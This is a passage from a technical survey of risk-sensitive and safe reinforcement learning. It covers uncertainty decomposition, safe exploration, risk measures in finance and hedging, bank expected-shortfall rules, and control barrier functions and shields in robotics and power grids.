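A robust agent considers only the worst model. A Bayesian agent gives each model a probability and can then calculate how much of its uncertainty comes from ignorance. Suppose the robot thinks that route B's crash rate is either 0 or 10 percent, with equal probability. The mean return is 10 under the first model and 8 under the second, and the variances are 0 and 36. The total variance has two parts:

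Var(G) = variance of the models' means + mean of the models' variances = 1 + 18 = 19

The first part is epistemic and the second is aleatoric. A robot with a known crash rate of exactly 5 percent also faces a variance of 19, so the two robots face the same risk on a single trip.

The risk over many trips depends on whether the crash rate is known. If it is known, the variance of the average return over 1,000 trips is 19/1,000, or 0.019. If it is unknown, the variance is 1 + 18/1,000, or about 1.02. The variance is larger in the second case because a mistaken belief about the crash rate affects every robot in a fleet, while good and bad luck largely cancel out.

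Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, apply this split to the cost of each step. Their agent minimises

E[C] + the sum over t of √(b² × Eₜ + a² × Aₜ)

where C is the total cost, Eₜ and Aₜ are the epistemic and aleatoric variances of the cost at step t, and b and a are weights that the designer chooses. To estimate the variances, the agent learns a neural network with a probability distribution over its parameters. It draws many sets of parameters and simulates several runs with each. Differences between the sets' average costs indicate ignorance, while differences between runs with the same parameters indicate chance.

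Depeweg and colleagues trained policies on fixed datasets from two simulators. On an industrial control task, a policy that ignored risk had high costs, and in an example run its predicted and actual costs diverged after about 20 steps. Penalising only epistemic risk gave the best trade-off between low cost and accurate predictions, and adding an aleatoric penalty made the results worse. On a wind turbine task, the best policies included an aleatoric penalty, because turbulence raises costs most where the system is noisy. A single penalty on total variance could not have weighted the two kinds of risk differently for each task.

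The method assumes that the network can represent the true system and that the agent's belief about the parameters is sound. That belief is an approximation. Depeweg and colleagues found that one way of computing it gave a split close to that of a slower, more exact method, but two others did not.

A common alternative is to train several networks, called an ensemble, on the same task. The agent treats disagreement between them as a sign of ignorance. However, networks that have seen only ten crash-free trips on route B may all predict that it is safe, and the agent would then miss the danger.

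### Certifying states before visiting them

Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2016), in *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes*, use measurements from visited states to judge nearby ones. Each state has an unknown safety value, which must be at least h. A Gaussian process, a statistical model that treats nearby states as similar, turns noisy measurements into a lower bound l(s) and an upper bound for each state. The agent can certify a new state s′ if some state s in its safe set satisfies

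l(s) − L × d(s, s′) ≥ h

where d is the distance between the two states and L is the most that the safety value can change per unit of distance. Suppose the delivery robot needs a wheel grip of 0.3 and has established that the grip at one spot is at least 0.6. If grip changes by at most 0.05 per metre, all the ground within 6 metres is safe.

The algorithm, called SafeMDP, repeats four steps:

1. Certify as many states as the current bounds allow.
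2. Keep only those that the agent can reach and return from through certified states.
3. Among these, find the states where a good measurement could certify new ones, and travel safely to the most uncertain.
4. Take a measurement there and update the bounds.

Turchetta and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the agent never enters an unsafe state and eventually finds all the states it can safely reach, to a chosen accuracy. The proof assumes that the agent knows where each action leads and that safety varies smoothly from one state to the next. A narrow patch of black ice would break the second assumption, and the agent could judge the patch safe based on the dry ground around it and drive onto it.

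SafeMDP was tested in a simulation of a rover on a map of real Martian terrain, where slopes steeper than 30 degrees were unsafe. Each method ran for 525 iterations or until it attempted its first unsafe action. SafeMDP explored over 80 percent of the area it could safely reach and attempted no unsafe action. Random exploration and a version of SafeMDP without the safety threshold each attempted one. In a version that didn't check for a way back, the rover got stuck.

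These runs used narrower bounds than the proof requires, intended to make each iteration safe but not the whole run. If each iteration had an independent 1 percent chance of an error, the chance of completing 525 iterations without one would be about 0.5 percent. The result is therefore encouraging evidence from one map, but the theorem doesn't cover it.

### Keeping a way back

The idea of checking for a way back appears in earlier work by Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*. They observe that most exploration methods assume an agent can recover from any mistake, which is false for a helicopter that has crashed. They call a policy δ-safe if the agent could get home with probability at least δ when someone recalls it:

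E[P(the agent reaches home from S_T under π_r)] ≥ δ, for some return policy π_r

Here S_T is the agent's state at the recall time T. The expectation is over both chance and the agent's uncertainty about which model is true. The agent must have one return policy for all the models. If the way home is to the left in one model and to the right in another, it isn't enough that each model has a route, because the agent doesn't know which one to take.

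An agent also can't replace its uncertainty with an average model, because that model treats a fixed but unknown fact as a new random outcome on each attempt. Suppose the robot can drive down a ramp and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that it can climb back up. If the ramp is too steep, every attempt will fail, so the chance of getting home is 80 percent no matter how often the robot tries. In the average model, each attempt has a separate 80 percent chance of success, so a robot that keeps trying is certain to get home.

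Moldovan and Abbeel prove that deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so they use a stricter test that is easier to compute. The test uses the average model but subtracts a penalty of 2q(1 − q) for each uncertain move, where q is the agent's estimate of the probability that the move will work. On the ramp, q is 0.8, so the penalty is 0.32 per attempt. The expected number of attempts under the average model is 1.25, which makes the total penalty 0.4 and the estimated chance of getting home 0.6. The test is safe because this estimate is below the true chance of 0.8, but it doubles the apparent chance of being stranded and may rule out useful exploration.

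They also simulated a Mars rover in a 2 km by 1 km area and measured how much it reduced its uncertainty about the terrain in 15,000 steps.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |
| No requirement | 3,214 |

The unrestricted rover learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater, so caution does not always reduce exploration. Among the three restricted rovers, however, a weaker requirement allowed more exploration. With a requirement of 0.70, the owner accepts up to a 30 percent chance of losing the rover.

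Returnability protects only against getting trapped. A delivery robot that hits a pedestrian and then drives home still meets the requirement, so the robot needs a separate safety limit.

### Teachers and demonstrations

A teacher can also supply the missing knowledge. García and Fernández distinguish methods in which the agent asks for help from those in which the teacher decides when to step in. The teacher can be a person or a simple controller and doesn't have to be an expert. Asking for help works only if the agent detects that it lacks knowledge, and a robot that has made ten trips on route B without crashing may not ask. A teacher who watches every trip can step in without being asked, but has to notice the danger in time.

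García and Fernández warn that starting from demonstrations doesn't prevent dangerous situations when the agent later explores to improve. Even an agent that only imitates can leave the safe range. *ActSafeGuard* (2026) tested two robot-control models on four simulated handling tasks, with position limits set at the extremes of the training data, so every demonstration stayed within them. The trained models stayed within these limits in only 51 and 23 percent of steps on average.

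The tests used conditions like those in training, so an unfamiliar environment was not the main cause. The paper points to imperfect fitting, random sampling of actions and drift away from the training data. With limits this tight, even small deviations also count as violations, and the percentages do not show how many violations would have caused harm.

### Violations during training

Reinforcement learning without safeguards can cause many safety violations during training. In *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models* (2026), a standard reinforcement learning agent spent roughly 50,000 steps off the track while learning a simulated driving task. Four other methods had no violations during training because they trained entirely inside a learned simulator and took no actions in the actual environment, so their counts do not show whether their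 finished policies were safe.

The strongest recent evidence on learning in the actual environment comes from Wendl, As and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Exploration via Policy Priors*. Their algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy from a simulator or past data and uses it as a fallback. Before each action, the agent adds up three quantities:

- the cost it has incurred so far
- the predicted cost of taking the action and then following the fallback policy
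- an allowance for ignorance, based on disagreement within an ensemble

If the total is below the limit, the agent takes the action; otherwise it uses the fallback policy. Suppose the delivery robot may spend 3 minutes on the pavement and has used 1. A shortcut is predicted to add 0.5 minutes and the allowance is 2, so the total is 3.5 and the robot uses the fallback. Once more data has reduced the allowance to 1, the total is 2.5 and the robot can try the shortcut.

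SOOPER also has to encourage the agent to collect that data. It plans new behaviour in a learned model, where the agent earns a bonus for visiting situations in which the ensemble disagrees. The same disagreement makes an action harder to approve on the real machine. *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning* (2025) works similarly. Its agent stays safe under every plausible model but plans with an optimistic one, and learns if the outcome differs from the prediction.

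Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, expected cost stays within the limit in every training episode. The proof assumes smooth dynamics, a safe fallback policy and uncertainty estimates that contain the true dynamics. The neural networks in the experiments are not guaranteed to meet the last condition.

SOOPER was tested against three other algorithms on five simulated tasks whose physics differed from that used to train the starting policy. Its highest cost at any point in training stayed within the limit on all five tasks, and it performed at least as well as any other algorithm that met the limit. On a real remote-controlled race car that had to drive around three tyres, SOOPER roughly doubled the reward of its starting policy, and its average cost stayed within the limit throughout training.

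This is better evidence than simulation alone, but it concerns average costs. The simulated costs were generally averaged over 128 runs, and the car results over five repetitions of training. A single run could have exceeded the limit, and five repetitions are too few to establish a low crash rate. Wendl and colleagues leave two problems for future work: high-probability limits on entering particular states, and learning without resets. Both matter to the owner of a single robot, who cannot reset it after a serious crash.

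Hardware tests do not always test whether learning is safe. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a high-probability safety bound that holds throughout training if the initial policy is safe. Its experiments include a humanoid robot and a small drone, but both used policies trained in simulation, so these hardware tests provide evidence only about finished policies, not about learning on the machines.

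Safety measures during training can also slow learning. *Directional Constraints for Efficient Exploration in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports this problem with ATACOM, a method that restricts a robot's actions to those that respect its constraints. The restriction hampers exploration most early in training.

### Learning without exploring

Offline learning avoids crashes during training, but its records may not include the actions the agent later selects. If a robot's records contain only trips on route A, they provide no evidence about route B. A neural network will still produce an estimate for route B, and if that estimate is too high, the robot will choose route B despite having no data on it.

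Records from working systems often have large gaps. Depeweg and colleagues point out that the policy that generated their data varied its actions only slightly, leaving much of the state space unexplored. Their epistemic penalty steers the agent away from those unexplored regions.

Wendl and colleagues used a similar penalty to train a starting policy from 2 million recorded steps of a simulated navigation task. The policy met the cost limit and performed reasonably well, and SOOPER then improved it through careful exploration. The penalty alone could not have produced those improvements, because it discourages every unfamiliar action, including useful ones. Patient records have the same limitation, since they show the results only of treatments doctors chose to give.

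## Risk in finance

Exchanges have recorded prices for decades, so a trading agent can learn from far more past data than a delivery robot can. But price changes are partly random, so however much the agent learns, it cannot be certain whether a share will rise tomorrow. Researchers in finance therefore usually represent risk as a distribution of gains and losses.

This representation also suits finance because every outcome is measured in money. An investor can subtract a loss of 100 dollars from a gain of 150, whereas the owner of a delivery robot has to decide how many fast deliveries make up for one crash. Investors also accept moderate losses for a higher mean return. A rule that a portfolio must never lose value would keep all the money in cash, so forbidden states are less useful in finance than in robotics. The mapping study found only seven risk factors in economics, too few to test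 this explanation.

### Three trading problems

| Problem | State | Action | Reward | Common risk term |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portfolio choice | Current holdings and market conditions | How much of each asset to hold | Change in wealth, or the logarithm of its growth | Variance, Sharpe ratio or CVaR |
| Hedging | Market prices, current hedge, time left | How much of each hedging asset to hold | Change in the value of the hedged position, minus trading costs | Variance or CVaR of the final profit or loss |
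| Trade execution | Shares left to sell, time left, current price | How many shares to sell now | Money received, compared with the shares' value at the starting price | Variance or CVaR of the total proceeds |

In trade execution, risk comes from waiting, because the price can move before all the shares are sold. Suppose a fund has to sell 1,000 shares, and selling n shares in one period lowers the price it receives for them by 0.001n. Selling them all at once costs 1,000 × 1 = 1,000, while selling 100 in each of ten periods costs 10 × 100 × 0.1 = 100. But if the price changes between periods are independent, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the proceeds of the slower sale have a standard deviation of about 844. A risk-neutral agent prefers the slower sale, but one that maximizes expected proceeds minus λ times their variance prefers the immediate sale once λ exceeds about 0.0013.

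### The Sharpe ratio

The Sharpe ratio is the mean return above a risk-free rate, divided by the standard deviation of returns. Tamar, Di Castro and Mannor (2012), in *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria*, chose it partly because mutual funds report it every year. They also argue that people understand variance more easily than the coefficient in an exponential utility function.

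The agent divided money between two simulated assets. The liquid asset paid a fixed interest rate and could be sold at any step. The illiquid asset paid a rate that switched at random between a high and a low value, locked the money up for N steps, and sometimes defaulted. The state consisted of the share of money in the liquid asset, the shares due to mature in each of the next N steps, and the illiquid asset's current rate relative to its average. At each step, the agent either put a fixed fraction of its money into the illiquid asset or waited. The reward was the logarithm of the step's return, because logarithms of returns add up over a run.

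Tamar and colleagues trained policies for three objectives: the mean total reward, the mean with the variance limited to 20, and the Sharpe ratio. Variance cannot be estimated from a single run, so the algorithm kept running estimates of the mean and variance and updated the policy more slowly than the estimates. The algorithm guarantees only a local optimum. The policy trained only on the mean earned more than the variance-limited policy but took more risk, and the policy trained on the Sharpe ratio almost never bought the illiquid asset.

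Tamar and colleagues left this result for further research, but their formula probably explains it. They divided the mean by the standard deviation without subtracting the safe return. Suppose a safe asset gains 1 and a risky one gains 3 on average, with a standard deviation of 4. With a share w in the risky asset, their ratio is

(1 + 2w) / (4w)

An agent can divide its money between a safe asset that gains 1 and a risky asset whose gain has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 4. If it puts a fraction w in the risky asset, the ratio of its mean gain to its standard deviation is (1 + 2w)/(4w). This is 0.75 when all the money is in the risky asset, 3 when a tenth of it is, and 25.5 when a hundredth is, so the agent can raise the ratio without limit by putting less money in the risky asset. Subtracting the safe gain of 1 from the mean changes the ratio to 2w/(4w), which is 0.5 for every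 w above 0. The corrected ratio can help an investor choose between risky assets, but the investor needs another rule, such as a variance limit, to decide how much to put into them.

### Deep hedging

A call option gives its buyer the right to buy an asset at an agreed price on a later date. If a bank sells a call with an agreed price of 100, it owes 10 if the share ends at 110 and nothing if the share ends below 100. The bank can offset this risk by holding some of the shares. In the standard method, delta hedging, the bank holds a number of shares equal to the option's delta, which is the change in the option's price when the share price rises by 1. If the delta is 0.5, the bank holds half a share, so when the share price rises by 1, it loses 0.5 on the option and gains 0.5 on its holding.

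Delta hedging removes all the risk in the Black–Scholes model, which assumes constant volatility, continuous trading and no trading costs. In a real market, a bank that adjusts its hedge more frequently reduces its hedging errors but pays more in trading costs.

Buehler, Gonon and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Hedging*, trained neural networks to make this trade-off. The bank's final position is

cash received − amount owed on the option + trading gains − trading costs

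The networks minimise a convex risk measure of this position. The measure gives the cash the bank would have to add to make the position acceptable, so a lower value is better. Like a coherent measure, it must satisfy monotonicity and translation invariance. A mixture of two positions must also need no more cash than the same mixture of their separate requirements. CVaR and the exponential criterion are both convex risk measures when losses are counted as positive. Unlike a coherent measure, a convex measure can require more than ten times the cash for a position ten times as large.

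Training works as follows:

1. Simulate many price paths.
2. For each trading day, give a small network the market information and the bank's current holdings, and let it choose the new holdings.
3. Calculate the final position on every path and the risk measure across all the paths.
4. Adjust the networks' weights in the direction that lowers the risk measure, and repeat.

The networks need the current holdings as input because trading costs depend on how much those holdings change. Because the risk measure is static, the best policy may also depend on past gains, which the networks in the experiments did not receive. They may therefore have missed better policies.

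Buehler and colleagues tested the method over 30 trading days in a simulated market that followed the Heston model, in which volatility changes at random. The networks traded the share and a variance swap, a contract whose value depends on how much the share price fluctuates. Without trading costs and with CVaR at α = 0.5, the networks hedged almost as well as the strategy calculated from the Heston model. The bank would have to charge 1.94 for the option, compared with a risk-neutral price of 1.69. At α = 0.01, the required price rose to 3.49. This more cautious strategy reduced extreme losses but had a larger mean hedging error.

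Buehler and colleagues used the exponential criterion to study trading costs. The extra amount the bank had to charge grew roughly as the cost rate to the power of 2/3, so an eightfold increase in the rate would raise the extra charge about fourfold. Theory already predicted this for one hedging asset, but nobody had published the corresponding result for two. The method also worked on a larger problem with five independent markets. Training took 5.75 hours on a laptop, against 2.1 hours for one market, and the total error was 1.13, close to five times the single-market error of 0.20.

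### Hedging tests on market prices

All these results come from simulations. *Delta-Vega Hedging with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Colombi, Di Francesco and Rossi, 2026) reports that the 2019 journal version added a test on past prices of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, in which deep hedging outperformed a Black–Scholes hedge.

Colombi and colleagues hedged a call on the same index with two assets, the index itself and a second option that expires later. The second option offsets the effect of changes in volatility. Their agent observed the three prices, its two holdings and the two times to expiry, and chose new holdings between 0 and 1. The reward for each step was x − λx², where x is the step's profit or loss after costs.

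The sum of these rewards approximates the mean minus λ times the variance if results on different days are uncorrelated and their means are small. Otherwise, it can mislead the agent. For example, if the agent is equally likely to gain or lose 1 on the first day and the same result always repeats on the second, the total has a variance of 4, but the daily variances add up to only 2.

The agent trained on Heston simulations fitted to 2018 data and was tested on market prices from 2019 to 2022. Trading cost 0.01 percent of the value traded for the index and 1 percent for the option. The benchmarks were delta hedging and delta-vega hedging, which also uses the second option. The table gives the standard deviation of the total profit or loss over 60 trading days, as a percentage of the index's starting level.

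| Period | Delta | Delta-vega | Learned hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| 2020 | 2.18 | 1.03 | 0.72 |
| 2021 | 0.58 | 0.26 | 0.38 |
| 2022 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| All four years | 1.17 | 0.56 | 0.48 |

The learned hedge cost about as much as delta-vega hedging, 0.059 against 0.060 percent of the index's starting level. Its mean loss in the worst 5 percent of runs was 0.97 percent, against 1.84 percent for delta-vega hedging and 4.78 percent for delta hedging. Most of this advantage comes from the pandemic year of 2020, and delta-vega hedging was steadier in 2021 and 2022. The test has 1,193 runs but only 15 separate periods, too few for strong claims. The benchmarks also ignore trading costs, which favours the agent when those costs are high. In simulation, the agent scored slightly worse than delta-vega hedging at an option cost of 1 percent and clearly better at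 5 percent.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*, trained an agent directly on market history to hedge a changing collection of client options over 40 trading days, with a cost of 0.03 percent per trade. The agent observed only the index price and the collection's total delta, and chose what fraction of the delta to hedge. The reward was daily profit or loss after costs, and the agent optimised CVaR at α = 0.05. In training, it averaged the predicted tail over many separate moments, which only approximates the CVaR of a whole run.

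The agent learned from prices from 1996 to 2017. On prices from 2018 to 2023, its CVaR was a loss of 77.7, which was 3.1 percent smaller than the 80.2 for delta hedging. The best of six simpler rules, also tuned on the earlier data, achieved about half of that improvement.

The agent tended to hold fewer shares than a full hedge required, so it profited when the market fell. It reduced the tail loss by 8.9 percent in volatile falling markets but increased it by 7 to 10 percent in rising ones, and its mean profit was slightly lower than that of delta hedging. Chen and colleagues call this cost an insurance premium. One confidence interval for the overall improvement runs from 1.1 to 3.8 points. A more cautious interval, which accounts for all the test runs coming from one historical period, runs from −2.1 to 8.1 points, which includes zero.

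The best hedge can also depend on the measure used. In *Reinforcement Learning for Option Hedging* (2026), one learned hedge for a 56-day call on an S&P 500 fund had a larger typical error than Black–Scholes in the second quarter of 2025 (9.47 against 8.09). But it cost less to trade (4.77 against 5.70) and had a lower estimated probability of a shortfall (24 percent against 46 percent). A second learning method did worse than Black–Scholes on all three measures.

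### Expected shortfall in bank regulation

Bank regulators use tail measures to decide how much capital a bank must hold against trading losses. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards, formerly used VaR at the 99 percent level. Its current standard, published by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), uses expected shortfall, another name for CVaR. The level is 97.5 percent, which corresponds to α = 0.025 here. Banks that use their own risk models must calculate expected shortfall daily, both for the whole bank and for each trading desk that uses such a model.

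If losses follow a normal distribution, the new measure hardly changes the result, since the 99 percent VaR is 2.33 standard deviations above the mean loss and the 97.5 percent expected shortfall is 2.34. The measures differ when losses are rare and large. If a desk has a 0.5 percent chance of losing 100 million dollars and otherwise breaks even, its 99 percent VaR is zero because the loss occurs less than 1 percent of the time, but its 97.5 percent expected shortfall is 0.5 × 100/2.5 = 20 million dollars.

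The Basel Committee published its market risk standard in January 2016 and replaced it with a revised version in January 2019, according to *Revisions to market risk disclosure requirements*. The revised version has an effective date of 1 January 2023, but the Committee relies on national authorities to apply it, and several have delayed doing so.

In June 2026 the European Commission adopted a temporary regime for bank risk capital, covering 2027 to 2029. Reuters' *EU delays bank risk capital framework by three years, awaiting US, standards* describes it as a delay, while The Brussels Times' *EU adjusts Basel III rules to prevent market distortions for European banks* describes it as a set of adjustments, including a multiplier to offset higher capital requirements. The European Parliament and member governments had up to six months to object.

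Expected shortfall also matters less in practice if banks choose the standardised approach over their own models. *Permanent FRTB reforms seen as vital for IMA adoption* (Bautzer, 2026) reported in October that the temporary relief had done little to encourage the use of internal models in Europe. In December, *EC likely to ditch standardised rebate in final FRTB reforms* (Wilkes, 2026) reported that the Commission was still working on the final rules. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority has proposed adopting the Basel expected shortfall model.

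### Ruin

A trader who runs out of capital cannot wait for later gains to make up for the loss. In the language of the mapping study, ruin is a death state. Suppose a trader keeps 100 in an account and withdraws each day's profit. Each day the account earns 2 with probability 0.99 and loses everything with probability 0.01. The mean daily gain is

0.99 × 2 − 0.01 × 100 = 0.98

Trading stops after the loss, and the trader has only an 8 percent chance of lasting the year. The mean gain for the year is therefore about 90, rather than the 245 obtained by multiplying the daily mean by 250 trading days.

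A daily tail measure can also miss a much smaller risk of ruin. To keep the chance of ruin below 1 percent a year, the trader must keep the daily chance below about 1 in 25,000. At that limit, the loss of 100 adds only 0.16 to the daily expected shortfall at α = 0.025. An owner who cares about survival should therefore also limit the probability of ruin over the whole period.

An average can mislead even when no single loss wipes out the investment. Suppose an investment either grows by 50 percent or shrinks by 40 percent each year, with equal probability. The mean growth is 5 percent a year, so 100 dollars become 265 dollars on average after 20 years. A typical investor, with ten good years and ten bad ones, ends up with 35 dollars. A few lucky investors raise the average, as in Mead and colleagues' betting game.

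Maximising the expected logarithm of wealth avoids this mistake. In the example, the best choice under this objective is to keep a quarter of wealth in the investment each year and the rest in cash, which gives typical growth of about 0.6 percent a year. Since the logarithm of zero is minus infinity, the objective also rules out any choice with a known chance of losing everything, but it does not protect against a total loss that the model leaves out.

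### What past prices leave out

Price records are long but contain few crashes. Chen and colleagues' 22 years of training data include the dot-com crash and the 2008 financial crisis, but training on thousands of overlapping runs through these events does not add new crashes. A simulator can generate any number of crashes, but only of the kinds its model allows. When Chen and colleagues trained the same agent on simulated prices with constant volatility, its tail loss was 1.0 percent worse than delta hedging's. It was 1.1 percent better when the simulator used changing volatility, and 3.3 percent better when the agent trained on the same number of runs from historical data.

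Markets also change, so an agent that has correctly learned the distribution of past returns may still have the wrong distribution for next year. Colombi and colleagues describe a 2026 study by Zernikov that trained hedging agents on one year of S&P 500 data, tested them on the next, and found that their performance was fragile from year to year.

Tests on past prices usually assume that the agent's own trades would not have changed those prices. Chen and colleagues recalculated their results for trading cost rates from 0 to 0.2 percent, and the agent kept its advantage over delta hedging. But a fixed rate does not rise with order size, whereas a large order can use up the available buyers or sellers and move the price.

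Buehler and colleagues' framework can include this effect by making the next price depend on the size of the trade. If each share bought raises the price by 0.001 percent, an order for 1,000 shares raises it by 1 percent. They say the real difficulty is modelling how a trade in one asset moves the prices of others, such as options on a share. Historical prices alone do not show how the market would have responded to a new trader's orders. The trader can measure that response by placing real orders, but mistakes then lose money.

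## Risk in engineering

Engineers can often list a machine's dangers before it first runs, and they know enough physics to predict which actions lead to them. The machine can often avoid those dangers too. A robot can usually brake before it reaches a wall, whereas a trading agent cannot stop a price from falling. Engineers therefore tend to represent risk as states that the machine must not enter and physical limits that it must not exceed. The engineering papers in the mapping study fit this pattern, since most of their risk factors were hazard states, death states or constraints.

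In a power grid, a long overload can permanently damage a transmission line, and a generator can change its output only gradually. *RL2Grid* (Marchesini, Donnot and colleagues, 2025) includes such limits in a benchmark designed with grid operators. The agent runs a simulated grid for a month in five-minute steps, either by switching connections at substations or by changing how much the generators produce.

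They write that limits that apply at every moment describe grid safety better than limits on accumulated cost, although existing algorithms handle accumulated cost more easily. A power line that runs at 150 percent of its capacity for one hour and at 50 percent for the next has an average load of 100 percent, but it may have failed in the first hour.

### Correcting an unsafe action

A control barrier function turns a safety limit into a rule for each action. The designer chooses a function h of the state that is zero or more in safe states and negative in unsafe ones. Every action must then satisfy

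rate of change of h ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive number (here unrelated to the tail fraction in CVaR). Far from danger, h is large and may fall quickly. At the boundary h is zero and may not fall at all, so a machine that starts in a safe state stays in one.

Suppose the delivery robot is d metres from a wall and drives towards it at v metres per second. Its brakes can slow it by up to 2 m/s each second, so it needs v²/4 metres to stop. A suitable function is the distance left over after an emergency stop:

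h = d − v²/4

If the robot accelerates at a, h changes at the rate −v(1 + a/2). With α = 1, the rule becomes

a ≤ 2(h/v − 1)

The next table shows what happens if the robot is moving at 4 m/s and its policy proposes to accelerate at 1 m/s².

| Distance to wall | h | Highest permitted acceleration | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 8 | 2 m/s² | The robot accelerates as proposed |
| 8 m | 4 | 0 | The robot holds its speed |
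| 6 m | 2 | −1 m/s² | The robot brakes at half force |
| 4 m | 0 | −2 m/s² | The robot brakes at full force |

A program called a safety filter checks each proposed action in this way and makes the smallest change that satisfies the rule. For a robot that can set its velocity u directly, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, give the correction as a formula. If ∇h · u is below −αh, the filter replaces u with

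u + (−αh − ∇h · u) × ∇h / ‖∇h‖²

Here ∇h points in the direction in which h rises fastest, which for an obstacle is directly away from it. Suppose the robot is 1 metre from a post, h is that distance and α is 1. If the policy proposes moving at 3 m/s towards the post and 2 m/s sideways, the filter cuts the approach speed to 1 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged.

The filter needs the robot's position and speed, the obstacles' positions, and a model of how the robot responds to its controls. It does not need the reward or the workings of the policy. It must also run often, because a robot at 4 m/s covers 2 metres between checks that are half a second apart.

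### What a robot learns behind a filter

Yang and colleagues trained a simulated robot to cross an area with obstacles and tested it on 1,000 random layouts. They trained some versions with a filter and penalized some for proposing actions that the filter would correct. The table gives the percentage of successful runs.

| Training method | Filter on during the test | No filter during the test |
|---|---|---|
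| No safety method | – | 51.4 |
| Filter | 98.8 | 38.7 |
| Penalty | – | 91.9 |
| Filter and penalty | 99.0 | 92.7 |

Once the filter was removed, the robot that had trained with only a filter did worse than the robot that had trained with no safety method. The filter had corrected its mistakes, so it never experienced their consequences. The penalty explains nearly all the success without a filter, since the difference between 91.9 and 92.7 percent could easily be chance. The filter mainly prevented violations during training.

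Yang and colleagues then trained policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot, and ran them on the physical robot without a filter. The robot avoided obstacles even when its commands would have steered it into them. It also climbed stairs 0.3 metres high, where a policy trained without the method stumbled. They demonstrated both behaviours but did not report success rates.

They left out the filter partly because noisy sensors make it hard to determine a real robot's exact state. In the simulated test, however, removing the filter from the robot trained with both methods raised its failure rate from 1.0 to 7.3 percent. Anyone who runs a robot near people has a good reason to keep the filter and add a margin for sensor error.

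### Blocking actions that could break a rule

A shield works from a formal specification, a set of rules precise enough for a computer to check. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) write the rules in temporal logic, which can express conditions on the order and timing of events. One of their examples is the control of a 100-litre hot water tank. Each second, up to 1 litre flows out, and between 1 and 2 litres flow in if the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds.

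The designer builds the shield before training starts:

1. Translate the rules into an automaton, a set of states with an error state for any broken rule.
2. Write a rough model of the tank that allows everything the real tank could do.
3. Combine the two into a game in which the environment chooses the flows and the agent chooses the valve setting.
4. Find the states from which the agent can avoid the error state forever, whatever the environment does.
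5. During training and use, block every action that could lead out of those states.

The game for the tank has 602 states, and the computer built the shield in less than a second. The shield stops the agent from opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because at 94 litres, three seconds of inflow at 2 litres per second could fill the tank to 100. When the level is low, the shield keeps the valve open until the tank holds 4 litres, because three seconds of outflow could remove 3 litres.

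Some shields give the agent a list of permitted actions, while others replace a forbidden action after the agent has chosen it. With replacement, the agent may keep proposing unsafe actions, so the shield has to stay on after training. In Alshiekh and colleagues' tank simulation, shielded agents found the best policy sooner than unshielded ones. In a simple driving simulation, the shielded car never crashed, but the unshielded car was still crashing at the end of training.

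The game contains no probabilities, so a shield that forbids crashes would block route B however rare the crashes were, as the worst-case criterion would. If every route could end in a crash, no shield could enforce the rule.

### When the model is wrong

Suppose ice halves the robot's maximum deceleration to 1 m/s². At 4 m/s it now needs 8 metres to stop, but the filter is still set for 4. If the robot starts braking as hard as it can 4 metres from the wall, as the filter allows, it hits the wall at about 2.8 m/s.

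The shield has a similar weakness. If the inflow can reach 3 litres per second, opening the valve at 93 litres could bring the total to 102. Alshiekh and colleagues also count any behaviour that contradicts the model as a win for the agent, because the shield only has to work when the model is correct. Once the shield detects such behaviour, it no longer blocks anything. A real plant would need a separate fallback for this case, such as an overflow pipe.

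Learning the model from data does not remove the problem. In *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a filter based on a learned model kept a simulated quadrotor safe, and the lowest h in each run was about 0.24 to 0.36. On two simulated running robots with a speed limit, the lowest h stayed near −7.8 and −18.8 throughout training. The paper concludes that the filter was inactive there because the model's error margin was large and every action trivially satisfied the rule. An inactive filter makes no corrections, but neither does a filter attached to a perfectly safe policy, so engineers should monitor h as well as the number of corrections.

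As a precaution, designers usually assume that the robot's brakes are weaker than they normally are. If they assume a deceleration of 1 m/s² when the brakes can achieve 2 m/s², the calculated maximum speed for stopping within 6 metres falls from 4.9 to 3.5 m/s.

### A shield on a simulated power grid

*Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation* (Malik, 2026) tested a simpler shield on Grid2Op, the simulator underlying RL2Grid. The shield simulates each action one step ahead and does nothing instead if it predicts that any line will exceed 98 percent of its capacity. The most elaborate controller also had a high-level policy that chose among a few simple changes to the network.

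In the stress test, each run began with the loss of a line on a small grid. The table gives averages over 20 runs of at most 200 steps. A loading of 1 means a line is at its limit.

| Controller | Steps survived | Peak line loading | Rejected actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy alone | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Policy with shield | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| High-level policy with shield | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |

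The shielded policy survived three times as long as the ordinary policy, but its peak loading of 1.14 still exceeded the limit. Rejecting an action does not relieve a line that an outage has already overloaded, and a one-step check misses overloads that take longer to build up. Alshiekh and colleagues' method avoids the second problem by considering all future steps, which would be much harder on a large grid.

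On a larger grid, every controller survived all 200 steps, including the unshielded policy, so Malik's evidence for shielding comes mainly from the small grid under stress. If each step lasts five minutes, as in RL2Grid, the test covers less than 17 hours. The preprint still contains drafting notes and describes the shield's fallback action in two different ways, so its figures need independent confirmation.

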